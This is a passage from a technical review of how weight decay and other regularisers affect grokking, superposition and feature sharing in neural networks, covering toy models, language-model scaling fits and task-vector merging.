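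A random vector would give almost the same ratio. In a space of P dimensions, any K perpendicular directions contain on average a fraction K/P of a random vector's squared length. In the companion paper on single tasks, Xu used 16 to 24 directions in a space of about 290,000 dimensions. For 24 directions, the random value of ρ is

√(1 − 24/290,000) = 0.99996.

Even a vector with 3% of its length along the main directions would have a ratio that rounds to 1.000. The main directions also come only from the attention weights, so any difference in the rest of the network automatically counts as perpendicular.

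The companion paper acknowledges that high dimensionality explains the value near 1 and adds a comparison with random directions. The main directions captured 1.8 to 2.9 times as much of the vector as random ones did. The vector therefore has some structure, but it was also less perpendicular to the path than a random vector would be. Xu nevertheless cites the comparison as evidence that the two are perpendicular.

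The ratio does not distinguish networks that generalise from those that don't. In the companion paper, it was about 1.000 both with and without weight decay. It was also about 1.000 for two operations that never generalised, even at λ = 1.

### The order in which tasks generalise

Multiplication came first, or tied for first, in 14 of the 15 three-task runs with weight decay. Xu reports the full order as multiplication, then the sum of squares, then addition, but this order occurred without ties in only six of the 15 runs. The sum of squares came last in five of the nine runs at λ = 0.3 or below.

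With two tasks, the gap between multiplication and addition averaged only 67 to 200 steps from λ = 0.2 upwards, about as long as the 100 or 200 steps between Xu's saved checkpoints. At λ = 0.1, addition leads by 866 steps on average in the preprint's table. The text mentions only one run in which addition led, by 100 steps, so either the table or the text must be wrong.

The gaps are wider with three tasks and strong decay. At λ = 1, addition came 1,600 to 12,600 steps after multiplication. However, repeating the run with the widest gap, using the same seed, gave a gap of 7,400 steps.

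The order differs from how quickly a network learns each operation alone. In the companion paper, the sum of squares took about 1,900 steps, multiplication 2,600 and addition 2,900. Xu may therefore be right that squares benefit from multiplication, but that explanation would also have to account for why a network trained on them together learns multiplication before the sum of squares.

### Why weight decay favours general solutions

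Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) give the best-known explanation of grokking under weight decay in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*. They assume that a network can fit its training data with two kinds of circuit, which are internal mechanisms that turn inputs into answers. One kind memorises the examples and the other computes the general rule.

Each circuit produces logits, the scores that the network converts into probabilities. Once every training answer is correct, the network can still lower its loss by making the correct logits larger, which usually requires larger weights. Weight decay penalises large weights, so the two pressures together favour more efficient circuits, which produce the same logits with a smaller weight norm.

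Grokking requires the general circuit to be more efficient than the memorising circuit but slower to learn. The network memorises first. As the general circuit grows, it takes over producing the logits, and the memorising circuit shrinks. Varma and colleagues built a simple simulation with these properties and reproduced the delay between memorising and generalising. The test loss stayed high when they made the general circuit less efficient, and the delay disappeared when they made both circuits equally fast to learn.

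Whether the memorising circuit disappears completely depends on how output grows with the weights. Suppose that multiplying a circuit's weights by c multiplies its output by c^κ, and that the memorising circuit needs twice the norm of the general one to produce the same logits. If κ = 1, the total squared norm is smallest when the general circuit supplies 80% of the output. If κ is 2 or more, it is smallest when the general circuit supplies all of the output.

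A memorising circuit must store every new example, so it becomes less efficient as the training set grows. The general circuit does not. Varma and colleagues therefore predicted a critical dataset size at which the two are equally efficient, and they confirmed two consequences:

- A network that has already generalised returns to poor test accuracy if training continues on a much smaller dataset. They call this ungrokking.
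- A network trained near the critical size can rise late to an intermediate test accuracy, such as 83%. They call this semi-grokking.

The theory also predicts that the critical dataset size depends on whether there is any weight decay but not on its strength. Jermyn found something similar in toy autoencoders, where general features appeared at the same dataset size regardless of the weight decay. Stronger decay should still make the switch happen sooner, as it did in most of Xu's sweep.

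*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023) had already traced this change inside a network trained on modular addition. The network memorised its data in the first 1,400 epochs (passes through the training set). From then until about epoch 9,400, it formed a circuit based on sine and cosine waves, while test loss stayed flat and the sum of the squared weights fell. Test accuracy rose only in the last stage, which ended at epoch 14,000, as weight decay removed the memorised solution. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still presents competition between circuits as an explanation of grokking and cites ungrokking and semi-grokking as confirmed predictions.

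Using one circuit for several tasks may reduce the weight norm in the same way as sharing a neuron. Xu did not measure the norm of each circuit, so the sweep can't show whether this reduction led the networks to share anything. Furuta and colleagues' experiments suggest that the reduction would be limited for addition and multiplication, which seem to need different input features.

### Earlier phase diagrams

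Xu was not the first to map grokking against weight decay. *Towards Understanding Grokking* (2022) recorded how many steps networks took to reach 90% accuracy on training and validation data at many combinations of learning rate and weight decay. It divided the results into four phases:

- Comprehension means that the network generalises without a long delay.
- Grokking means that it generalises only after a long delay.
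- Memorisation means that it fits only the training data.
- Confusion means that it fits neither set.

Grokking appeared between comprehension and memorisation. The explanation was that the outcome depends on whether the output layers or the representation of the inputs learns faster. If the output layers learn quickly and the representation learns slowly, the network memorises. More weight decay on the output layers can change which learns faster.

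Thresholds on accuracy and training time define these phases, so even a smooth change in training time produces a boundary on the map. A longer time limit can move that boundary. Xu's fast and slow regimes have the same weakness.

### Several explanations for the same timing

A training time proportional to 1/λ doesn't reveal what the network is doing, because quite different theories predict it. In *Omnigrok*, Liu and colleagues derived it from shrinkage alone. If a network has fitted its data and only weight decay still acts, its weight norm falls exponentially. The time to get from a starting norm w_0 to the norm w_c at which it generalises is then

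steps = ln(w_0/w_c) / (ηλ),

where η is the learning rate.

In *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026) derived a similar law for the delay between memorising and generalising. Across 293 runs, the delay scaled inversely with weight decay and learning rate. The squared weight norm fell by a factor of 7.5 to 28.5 during the transition. Their formula predicted individual delays with an average error of 35%.

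*Grokking in Linear Estimators* (2023) found the same timing in linear models, which cannot learn new features. Kim (2026) explains why in *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*. Some directions in weight space have no effect on the training predictions, so only weight decay changes the weights along them. Unwanted components in those directions shrink at a rate set by η and λ, and test error falls as they do. In Kim's formula, momentum speeds this up by a factor of 1/(1 − β), where β is the weight on past steps.

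*Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (2025) gives a contrasting explanation of the 1/λ law. In its theory, the gradient that builds new features is proportional to the weight decay, so decay acts as the learning rate for features. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) confirms that the timing is the same in models with fixed features and models that learn them. Xu's sweep is consistent with both kinds of theory, and neither requires several algorithms to overlap in the weights.

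Multiplying η, λ and the number of steps gives a rough measure of the total decay before a network generalises. In Xu's companion paper, networks trained only on addition needed a total of about 2.9 at η = 0.001 and λ = 1. In a much slower set-up, with η = 0.00005, λ = 0.1 and an extra layer, they took 570,000 steps to generalise, again a total of about 2.9.

The two-task networks needed a total of about 8 to 10 when λ was between 0.1 and 0.5. If shrinkage alone explained this, the starting norm would have to be at least 3,000 times the norm at which the networks generalised. In Truong and colleagues' runs, it was only about three to five times as large. Weight decay may therefore determine how fast the networks train, but something else makes two tasks take about three times as long as one. The network may need longer to build circuits that work for both tasks.

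#### Holding the weight norm fixed

Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026) later tested, in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, whether networks must reach a particular weight norm to generalise. When the norm was free to change, networks trained on modular addition generalised at nearly the same norm, even when the learning rate varied tenfold. They then held the norm fixed by rescaling the weights after every training step.

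The networks generalised at every fixed norm the researchers chose, so they did not need a small norm, but the time they took to generalise grew exponentially with the norm. Raising the norm by 10% roughly doubled it. Rescaling the weights just once had little effect, because training soon restored the norm.

The result may not carry over to Xu's Transformers because they use LayerNorm, which rescales the hidden state to a standard size. Truong and colleagues found that LayerNorm weakens the link between the total weight norm and what the network computes. With LayerNorm, only the norm of the output weights stayed close to a fixed value when networks generalised.

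### Too much weight decay

Very strong decay can stop a network from learning at all. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) trained networks with about 12,000 weights on addition modulo 10. The share of runs that generalised rose from 20% without decay to 27% at λ = 0.01 and 90% at λ = 0.1, then fell to zero at λ = 1.

The best weight decay strength, λ, depends heavily on the training method. In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026), plain networks trained with stochastic gradient descent learned fastest at λ = 0.001, while Transformers trained with AdamW did best at λ = 5. Part of this 5,000-fold difference comes from the learning rates, η, since the shrinkage per step, ηλ, differs by about 170-fold.

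Xu's two-task networks learned more slowly than expected at λ = 1, which may be the start of such a decline. Xu did not test stronger decay, so it is unclear whether training on two tasks lowers the strength at which decay starts to hurt.

Weight decay may also matter long after a network has generalised. *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* (2026) reports that generalisation can collapse late in training, in a way that depends on weight decay. Xu's grokking step is the step at which test accuracy first becomes high, so it cannot show a later collapse.

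### Grokking without weight decay

Power and colleagues saw the longest delay before generalisation in a run without weight decay, but many networks trained without it never generalise. Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) argue in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* that rounding errors often cause these failures.

Once a network without weight decay has fitted its training data, it can keep lowering its loss by scaling up all its logits by the same factor, which makes its answers more confident without changing them. The loss uses the softmax function, which divides the exponential of each logit by the sum of all the exponentials. When the correct logit exceeds the others by about 17, each of the other exponentials is less than a ten-millionth of the correct one, and standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds them away in the sum. The computed loss and the gradient for the correct answer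 then become exactly zero, which can stop learning before the network generalises.

Prieto and colleagues tested this explanation in three ways. Using 64-bit numbers in the softmax let networks improve for longer. Replacing the exponential with StableMax, a function that grows more slowly, produced grokking without weight decay on modular arithmetic and other standard tasks. Removing the part of each gradient that points along the current weights let networks generalise without the initial period of overfitting. In one example, test accuracy reached 100% within 400 steps.

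With StableMax, the weight norm rose substantially while the networks generalised. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) also reports networks that generalised on modular arithmetic without weight decay while their weight norms kept rising. So grokking can't require a falling norm, although weight decay may still favour more efficient circuits.

On this account, weight decay helps mainly because it stops the network from scaling up its logits. Logit scaling also explains the delay under weight decay. At first, larger logits reduce the loss by more than they add to the penalty. Training improves the answers themselves only once these two effects balance.

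Rounding errors could also explain why Xu's networks never learned at λ = 0. Those networks used the same kind of loss, and their final layers can scale up the logits even with LayerNorm. Repeating those runs with StableMax would test this. If the networks then learned both tasks, their k* and the overlap between their circuits would show how much of the sharing depends on weight decay.

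## Other ways of regularising a network

Weight decay penalises the size of the weights. Other regularisers penalise the activity of neurons, disturb neurons at random or limit the number of connections. Comparing them with weight decay helps separate the effects of small weights from the effects of regularisation in general.

### An L1 penalty on activations

An L1 penalty sums absolute values instead of squares. When applied to activations, it adds λ times the sum of the hidden neurons' absolute outputs to the loss on each input.

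Suppose a feature has a vector of length 1 in a layer of four neurons. The vector could use one neuron, (1, 0, 0, 0), or all four equally, (½, ½, ½, ½). Weight decay penalises both equally because their squared lengths are the same. When the feature is active at strength 1, the L1 penalty is λ for the first vector and 2λ for the second, so the L1 penalty favours giving each feature a single neuron.

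Weight decay removes the rarest features first, while an activation penalty removes the weakest first. An activation penalty applies only when the feature is active, so it is proportional to the feature's frequency p. The error from leaving the feature out is also proportional to p, so p cancels out of the one-feature calculation. For strengths between 0 and 2, storing the feature lowers the total loss whenever λ is below about 1.45, whether the feature appears in half of all inputs or in one in a million.

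Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, tested this penalty in a network with hidden neurons. The data had 512 features, each active in one input in 64, so eight were active at a time on average. A fixed random matrix compressed them into 64 numbers, from which the network had to recover the features using 1,024 ReLU neurons. The researchers presented the features one at a time and called a neuron monosemantic if a single feature accounted for more than 99.9% of its summed response.

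Even without regularisation, networks trained at different learning rates reached the same loss with very different numbers of monosemantic neurons. At the highest rate, 503 of the 512 features had one monosemantic neuron each and five had two. At low rates, many neurons responded to most of the features.

### Starting with negative biases

The monosemantic neurons had clearly negative biases, so Jermyn and colleagues started every bias near −1. The typical input to a neuron was only about 1/8, so at first no neuron was active and the network could not learn. They therefore applied weight decay to the biases alone, which slowly moved the biases towards zero until neurons became active. They switched this decay off for the second half of training, so the final network minimised the loss without any penalty.

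With a sufficiently negative starting bias, networks typically had between 0.6 and 1 monosemantic neurons per feature. In the 1,024-neuron networks described above, 65 neurons still responded to many features and together added a faint copy of the input features to the output.

Jermyn and colleagues compared this bias method with L1 penalties of several strengths. The best L1 network had a similar number of monosemantic neurons. The researchers call the losses comparable in their text but say in a caption that the bias method's loss was lower, so its advantage was probably small. A strong L1 penalty harmed performance on the task, while a weak one left more neurons responding to several features.

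The bias method instead depends on timing, since fewer neurons become monosemantic if the biases decay before the network has learned its features. On a harder task, which required computing the absolute differences between two sets of features, slower decay produced more monosemantic neurons. Weight decay on biases can therefore increase the mixing of features within neurons, but these results are little evidence about the effect of weight decay on the other weights.

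The L1 penalty also has a loophole in this network. Shrinking a ReLU neuron's input weights and bias and enlarging its output weights by the same factor leaves the network's output unchanged. Training could therefore bring the penalty close to zero unless weight decay or something else kept the output weights small. The toy autoencoder has no such loophole because it uses the same weights for writing and reading.

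### Polysemantic neurons that arise by accident

Polysemantic neurons respond to several unrelated features. An L1 penalty usually makes them less common, but Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2023), in *Incidental polysemanticity*, showed that it can also produce them even when there is a neuron for every feature. They trained a toy autoencoder with no biases and at least as many hidden neurons as features, on inputs that each had exactly one active feature.

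Let a be the size of the weight between feature i and one neuron. Apart from interference and a constant factor, training with the L1 penalty changes it at the rate

(1 − ‖w_i‖²) a − λ.

The first term is larger for larger weights, while the second is the same for all of them. Weights above λ / (1 − ‖w_i‖²) therefore grow and weights below it shrink. If ‖w_i‖² is 0.9 and λ is 0.01, the threshold is 0.1, so a weight of 0.2 grows while a weight of 0.05 shrinks. As the feature's vector becomes concentrated in fewer neurons, its length approaches 1 and the threshold rises, until only one neuron represents the feature.

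Weight decay does not have this effect under plain gradient descent, because it shrinks all of a feature's weights by the same proportion. A feature that starts out spread across many neurons can stay that way.

Under the L1 penalty, the neuron that starts with the largest weight for a feature is the most likely to end up representing it. In a network with m neurons, the same neuron has the largest starting weight for two given features with probability 1/m. If its weights for the two features have the same sign, the features interfere and the neuron ends up representing at most one of them. If the signs are opposite, the output ReLU removes the interference, as it does for an opposite pair, and the neuron can represent both.

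Half of these coincidences involve opposite signs, so n features should produce about n²/(4m) polysemantic neurons. For 256 features, that means about 64 in a layer of 256 neurons and four in a layer of 4,096. The trained networks followed this formula closely. Under the formula, reducing the expected number to one would take about 16,000 neurons, or 64 per feature.

In the experiment, these accidents were harmless because no two features were ever active together, so they could not interfere. A commenter on the post predicted that polysemantic neurons would become much rarer, or disappear, if features sometimes appeared together. Lecomte and colleagues agreed that this needed testing, but expected the competition between neurons to matter more in most cases because unrelated features seldom appear together.

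Shi and colleagues report that noise can also preserve such accidental overlaps, citing *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, a follow-up by the same group. The type of noise must matter, because independent Gaussian noise of equal strength on every neuron disturbs the reading of a feature by the same amount however the feature's vector is spread across neurons, so it gives no advantage to using a single neuron.

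These accidental polysemantic neurons are not a sign of superposition, because Lecomte and colleagues' networks had at least as many dimensions as features.

### Dropout

Dropout switches off a random fraction D of the neurons at each training step and usually multiplies the outputs of the rest by 1/(1 − D), which keeps each neuron's average output the same. Dropout favours spreading a feature over several neurons. If one neuron supplies an output of 1, dropout adds an average squared error of D/(1 − D), which is 1 at D = 0.5. If four neurons supply a quarter each, the added error at D = 0.5 is 0.25.

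In *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory*, Marshall and Kirchner (2024) analysed this spreading as a way of protecting information. If five layers each drop 20% of their neurons, a network without redundancy would preserve only about a third of its information capacity, while an ideal redundant code could preserve four fifths. In trained image autoencoders, stronger dropout generally concentrated the variance of the activations in fewer directions, which is a sign of redundancy. The researchers did not count features.

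Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, estimated the number of features in networks trained on three parity tasks of four bits each, with control inputs to select the task. The networks had between 16 and 128 hidden neurons, and dropout ranged from 0 to 90%.

The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on each network's hidden layer and calculated the share f_i of the total activation that belonged to each candidate feature. The effective number of features is then

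F = exp(−Σ f_i log f_i).

Four features with equal shares of the activity give F = 4, while shares of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% give F = 2.6. F can therefore fall without any feature disappearing, if activity becomes less even. In 100 toy autoencoders, F had a correlation of 0.94 with reference values calculated directly from the weights.

Stronger dropout reduced F by up to half, with the largest drops in narrow networks. Bereska and colleagues propose that dropout spreads each feature over more neurons, so that it survives when some are dropped, and that this leaves room for fewer features. They draw on *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues, 2022), which describes features as competing for a fixed total number of dimensions, with many receiving none. On this account, dropout can increase polysemanticity while reducing superposition.

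However, they did not measure how many neurons each feature used. Accuracy also fell as dropout increased, so the networks may have had fewer features partly because they had learned less. Comparing networks with equal accuracy would help test this explanation.

A regulariser's effect on F can also depend on network size. Bereska and colleagues tested adversarial training, which uses inputs altered to cause mistakes, on small image datasets. Single-layer networks with eight hidden neurons lost features, while those with 512 gained them. Harder tasks also shifted the effect towards losing features. The researchers kept weight decay constant within each experiment, so they did not test whether the effect of weight decay reverses in the same way.

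In a grokking run on addition modulo 53 with a weight decay of 0.0002, F fell sharply as the network began to generalise. There was no matching run at zero decay, so it is unclear whether weight decay contributed to the fall.

### Limiting the number of weights

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained Transformers on Python code with most weights forced to be exactly zero. After each AdamW update, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually kept fewer weights, until only about one in 1,000 was non-zero in the sparsest networks. They also limited activations so that about one in four was non-zero.

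Limiting the number of nonzero weights discourages a network from storing features in overlapping dimensions. A neuron needs ten connections to read a feature that is spread evenly over ten dimensions, but only one if the feature has a dimension to itself. Weight decay still allows many weak connections, because a weight of 0.01 adds only a ten-thousandth as much to the penalty as a weight of 1, even though both count equally towards the limit.

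Sharing a neuron can still save connections. If three tasks need the same neuron and it reads four inputs, one shared neuron uses seven connections, while three copies use 15. But each additional task uses a whole connection, even if it needs only a small contribution from the neuron. The multi-task lasso would hardly penalise such a small contribution.

Gao and colleagues tested their networks on 20 simple coding tasks with two possible answers, such as choosing whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they removed as much of the network as they could while keeping the task loss at 0.15. The remaining circuits had roughly a sixteenth as many connections as those from a dense network with the same loss on Python code. The circuit for closing strings had only nine connections. Removing the circuits from the full network severely harmed its performance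 on the tasks, which showed that they were also necessary.

For a network of a given size, making more weights zero produced these smaller circuits but increased the loss on Python code. Making the network larger while keeping the number of non-zero weights fixed reduced both the loss and the size of the circuits. But sparse networks needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense ones of similar ability. Gao and colleagues also found it hard to go beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the circuits understandable.

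How the connections are selected may matter too. When Jermyn and colleagues tried fixed, random sparse connections in their toy networks, even modest sparsity raised the loss significantly. Gao and colleagues' later method selects which connections to keep during training.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in these transformers each have an understandable role, far more than in dense networks. On complex tasks, however, Gao and colleagues still found concepts spread over several parts of the sparse network that also did other work. They measured the size of circuits rather than the number of stored features, so it is unknown whether the sparse networks stored fewer features or a similar number with less overlap.

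### How the methods compare

The table includes both neurons that respond to several features and neurons that serve several tasks under "sharing".

| Method | What it penalises or limits | Features stored | Sharing | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | Squared size of the weights | Fewer when features are independent, with rare ones lost first | Tasks share more neurons, and correlated features share directions | Theorems on neuron sharing and toy experiments on features |
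| L1 penalty on activations | Total activity of the neurons | Not measured, but weak features should disappear first | Usually fewer polysemantic neurons, though some arise by accident | Theory and toy networks |
| Negative starting bias | Nothing in the final loss | Not measured | Fewer polysemantic neurons | Toy networks on three tasks |
| Dropout | Reliance on single neurons | Up to half as many, as measured by F | Features probably spread over more neurons | One small set of tasks, where accuracy also fell |
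| Adversarial training | Errors on altered inputs | More in wide networks, fewer in narrow ones | Not measured | Several network types on small image datasets |
| Limit on non-zero weights | Number of connections | Not measured | Smaller circuits for each task, with some overlap remaining | 20 simple coding tasks, checked by removing parts of the network |

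## Evidence from large language models

A complete list of features is available for the toy networks but not for large language models, so Liu and colleagues used tokens in place of features.

### Tokens as features

They analysed four families of openly available models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The output layer of each model contains one vector per token. To predict the next token, the model takes the dot product of its final hidden state with each vector, and the softmax turns these scores into probabilities. Token i's vector corresponds to w_i in the toy autoencoder, the vocabulary size to n, and the width of the hidden state to m. The vocabularies have more than 50,000 tokens, while the hidden states have at most several thousand dimensions.

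Every token vector in each model had a length above zero. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models represent every token and are therefore in strong superposition. The average vector length hardly depended on model width.

They also rescaled all the vectors to length 1 and calculated the overlap of every pair. The average squared overlap fell roughly as 1/m, but they did not fit a line because the values were so noisy.

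Finally, they measured how well each model predicted text from four collections, including Wikipedia articles and books, and fitted the losses with

L = C / m^a + L_0.

The fit uses the same constant C and exponent a for all models, but a separate L_0 for each of the 16 combinations of model family and text collection. L_0 includes the uncertainty inherent in language, which no model can remove. The fitted exponent was 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the value of about 1 in toy networks with strong superposition.

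A second estimate came from DeepMind's Chinchilla models, whose loss falls with the number of parameters N as N^(−0.35). In those models N grows with the width m as m^2.52, so the loss falls as m^(−α), where α is 0.35 × 2.52, or 0.88 ± 0.06.

### From overlap to loss

The toy autoencoder has a squared error, whereas language models minimise the negative logarithm of the probability they give to the correct token. Liu and colleagues argue that overlap affects both losses in the same way. Suppose that token i is correct and that the final hidden state has length 1 and points along w_i. Token i then has the score ‖w_i‖, and any other token j has the score s_j = (w_i · w_j)/‖w_i‖. The loss is

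log(1 + Σ e^(s_j − ‖w_i‖)),

where the sum runs over all the other tokens. For small scores, e^(s_j) is about 1 + s_j + s_j²/2. The researchers attribute the sum of the s_j terms to the fact that several tokens can often continue the same text, and assume that it does not depend on width. That leaves the squared terms, which fall as 1/m.

For example, suppose 50,000 tokens have randomly directed vectors of length 10.8. If overlap had no effect, the correct token would receive half of the probability, for a loss of 0.69. Overlap adds about 0.03 to this loss at a width of 1,000 and about 0.015 at a width of 2,000. The added loss falls as 1/m, but it is small, and at a width of 1,000 it never exceeds 0.04, whatever the vector length. This mechanism alone would not explain a difference of several tenths in loss between a narrow and a wide model.

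### Why the match is not proof

Randomly chosen vectors also have an average squared overlap of 1/m, so an output layer would show roughly the same pattern before any training. The overlaps are therefore weak evidence of what the models learned. The lengths are somewhat more informative, because training could have shrunk the vectors of rare tokens to zero but did not.

However, a token vector can be long even if the model has learned little about when to use the token. At every position in the text, training lowers the scores of all tokens except the correct one. A token that never appears still gets these small updates, which can give it a long vector that points away from typical hidden states. In the toy autoencoder, by contrast, a missing feature needs no vector, because the correct output for it is usually zero.

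The Chinchilla exponent depends on the shapes the designers chose for their models. If depth had stayed fixed, N would have grown roughly as m², and the same law for N would have given an exponent of 0.70. If depth had grown in proportion to width, the exponent would have been 1.05. In the actual models, N grows as m^2.52, so doubling the width also makes a model about 1.4 times as deep, and the fit cannot separate the effect of width from that of depth.

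Liu and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest that the loss is the sum of a part that depends on width and a part that depends on depth. A designer with a fixed number of parameters would balance the two, so both parts should fall at similar rates. An exponent near 1 would then be consistent with their theory, but equally consistent with a theory in which depth sets the rate. *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws* (2026) also cautions that a calculation for a single narrow layer does not describe the whole computation of a deep network.

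Tokens are also an imperfect substitute for features. A model must represent many properties that no single token stands for, and the output layer does not show how the middle layers store them. Related tokens may also overlap because the overlap helps prediction, as in the word clusters of Prieto and colleagues. An average of squared overlaps does not distinguish helpful overlap from harmful overlap.

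All of these measurements come from finished models. Testing the explanation would require changing the amount of superposition while keeping the width, depth and data the same. Liu and colleagues suggest that more superposition may have improved performance in nGPT, an architecture that fixes hidden states and the rows of weight matrices at length 1. But nGPT changes much else about training, and they concede that such improvements might change C and not the exponent. In their review, Shi and colleagues treat the fits as support for an empirical connection whose mechanism is still unknown.

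### Strong superposition despite weight decay

The toy experiments suggest that weight decay should have prevented this superposition. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (Han, Bordt and colleagues, 2026) reports that λ = 0.1 has become a kind of default for pretraining language models, citing GPT-3, Llama and OLMo as examples. Liu and colleagues used the same value in their largest toy networks, which then stored only about one feature per dimension.

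The same λ can have different effects if the learning rates or training times differ, but this does not obviously resolve the puzzle. The total decay, λ times the sum of the learning rates over all steps, was about 6 to 20 in those toy networks, depending on their width. For a language model whose learning rate falls steadily from 0.0003 to zero, it would be 7.5 over 500,000 steps but only 0.3 over 20,000, so the comparison depends heavily on the length of training.

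Batch size may matter more. A token that occurs once in every 100,000 tokens appears about ten times in a batch of a million, so its gradient is fairly steady. The toy networks were trained on batches of 2,048 inputs, and a feature that occurs once in every 100,000 inputs is missing from 98% of them. AdamW's weight decay is therefore less likely to remove the token's vector than the toy feature's.

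The loss function could also contribute. To make one token much more probable than 50,000 others, the model needs large differences between scores, which favours long vectors. Liu and colleagues suggest that the softmax may be important. They also note that language is very sparse, since a sentence uses only a few of the available words, but they did not test either explanation.

Another possibility is that weight decay did not act on the token vectors. Training code can exempt chosen weights, and the toy networks' code exempted the biases. Researchers should therefore check whether each of the four families' training code exempted the embeddings or output layer before treating these models as a failure of the toy prediction.

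### Varying weight decay in language models

Han and colleagues trained models with the Llama-2 and OLMo-2 architectures from scratch at many strengths of weight decay. They then fine-tuned the models, which means training them further on a particular task. The table shows which of the tested strengths gave the lowest loss after pretraining and which gave the highest accuracy after fine-tuning on six reasoning tasks.

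| Model | Training tokens per parameter | Best λ for pretraining loss | Best λ after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 0.5 billion parameters | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 4 billion | 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 140 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

In the toy networks, weight decay near 1 removed even features that could have had their own dimension, but the largest language model in the table had its lowest loss at this strength. Either the thresholds from the toy networks do not apply to language models, or the features that weight decay removes from these models have little effect on the average loss.

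Han and colleagues also trained linear classifiers on the models' hidden states to recognise whether a film review was positive and which of four topics a news article covered. Stronger weight decay generally made these classifiers more accurate at every layer. This could happen because the model stores fewer competing features, because related features share directions, or because common features become more prominent. Sentiment and topic are broad properties that occur in much text, so the result doesn't show how weight decay affects rare features.

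The second measurement was the effective rank of attention matrices, which is roughly the number of directions that a matrix uses significantly. In the OLMo-2 models, λ = 1.0 roughly halved the rank of the matrix that determines which positions attend to each other, but the matrix that determines what information they pass on stayed close to full rank. This partly supports Kobayashi and colleagues' theory that weight decay favours few directions in attention layers. However, at the default of 0.1 both matrices were nearly full rank, so the effect may be negligible in many models that people use. Effective rank also doesn't measure how many features share each remaining direction.

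*The Fair Language Model Paradox*, which found higher losses on rare tokens, covered four models with between 270 million and 3 billion parameters. The experiments used film reviews and a vocabulary of 32,005 tokens. Tokens in the rarest group each appeared one to three times in the data, and those in the most frequent group about 20,000 to 59,000 times. Raising the weight decay λ from 0 to 1 increased the ordinary training loss from 0.051 to 0.068, but the loss with every distinct token weighted equally rose from 0.066 to 0.163.

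These losses are tiny because the models had nearly memorised the reviews, reaching almost 99% accuracy on the training text. The experiment therefore shows how weight decay affects memorisation of rare tokens. The effect may differ in a model that sees most of its text only once. The accompanying theory, like the one-feature calculation, gives a minimum frequency that rises with weight decay. It assumes at least as many dimensions as tokens, so it does not involve superposition.

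The optimiser can affect rare tokens more than weight decay does. Kar trained a small language model with a width of 64 and compared the probability it gave to rare tokens with their true frequency. With a common setting for how quickly the optimiser's running average of gradient size fades, the typical rare token's probability was about a fifteenth of its true frequency under Adam and about a tenth under AdamW. Adding weight decay therefore slightly reduced the bias in this model, the opposite of what would be expected if decay were the main cause. When the average faded much more slowly, the typical rare token's probability was about 94% of its true frequency.

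No published experiment appears to vary weight decay in a language model and then count its features or measure their overlap. In the closest study, *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) removed up to 60% of the weights from three language models with one to two billion parameters and examined the remaining features with sparse autoencoders. Pruning mostly destroyed frequent, generic features and preserved rare, specialised ones.

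Pruning affects features in the reverse of the order in which weight decay removes them from toy networks. The results don't contradict each other, because pruning happens after training, when the features no longer compete for space. But they show that removing small weights is a poor proxy for shrinking all weights during training. Borobia and colleagues also found that how well a feature's direction survived pruning did not predict how much the feature mattered to the model's output, so an experiment on weight decay would need to measure both.

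Han and colleagues' models may already provide much of the material needed to test whether stronger weight decay reduces superposition. Measuring the lengths and overlaps of the models' token vectors would show whether it does so in the output layer. Sparse autoencoders trained on the same models could extend the comparison to other features.

### Overlap between fine-tuned models

Evidence on how several tasks share the weights of a large language model comes mainly from model merging. Researchers start with copies of one base model that have been fine-tuned for different tasks, such as mathematics and programming. Subtracting the base model's weights from a copy's weights gives a task vector, which lists the changes that fine-tuning made. Adding several task vectors to the base model produces a single model for all the tasks, but it often performs worse on each task than the copy fine-tuned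 for that task.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping Low-Dimensional Overlap*, attribute this damage to what they call weight superposition. They compare weight changes by their effects on a layer's activations. For two weight changes u and v, the overlap is the average over inputs x of

(J(x)u) · (J(x)v),

where J(x) gives the response of the activations to a small change in the weights. Two changes to entirely different weights can therefore overlap if they affect the activations in similar ways. Xu's comparison of task heads would have missed this, because it used the weights alone. In weight superposition, each task vector is a mixture of a few capability directions, and these directions overlap in this sense.

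Their main lemma states that overlapping features in the activations lead to overlapping directions in the weights. It makes three assumptions:

1. Fine-tuning changes the weights so little that J(x) predicts the change in activations with a small error.
2. This change in activations is a combination of a few features from a large set, and the features overlap.
3. For each feature, some weight change produces it to within an error of η.

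Each task vector is then approximately the same combination of these weight changes, plus a part that doesn't affect the activations. For features of length 1, the overlap of two weight changes differs from the overlap of their features by at most 2η + η². If η is 0.1, features with an overlap of 0.3 come from weight changes that overlap by at least 0.09.

The result depends mostly on the third assumption, which supplies a matching weight change for every feature. The second assumption is more restrictive than it seems. Two features that share a direction but never occur on the same input have no overlap by this measure, so a layer can have more features than neurons without having the required overlap. Zhang and colleagues did not measure this overlap in their models. They also say that they relied heavily on language models to develop the proofs and had to correct many subtle errors.

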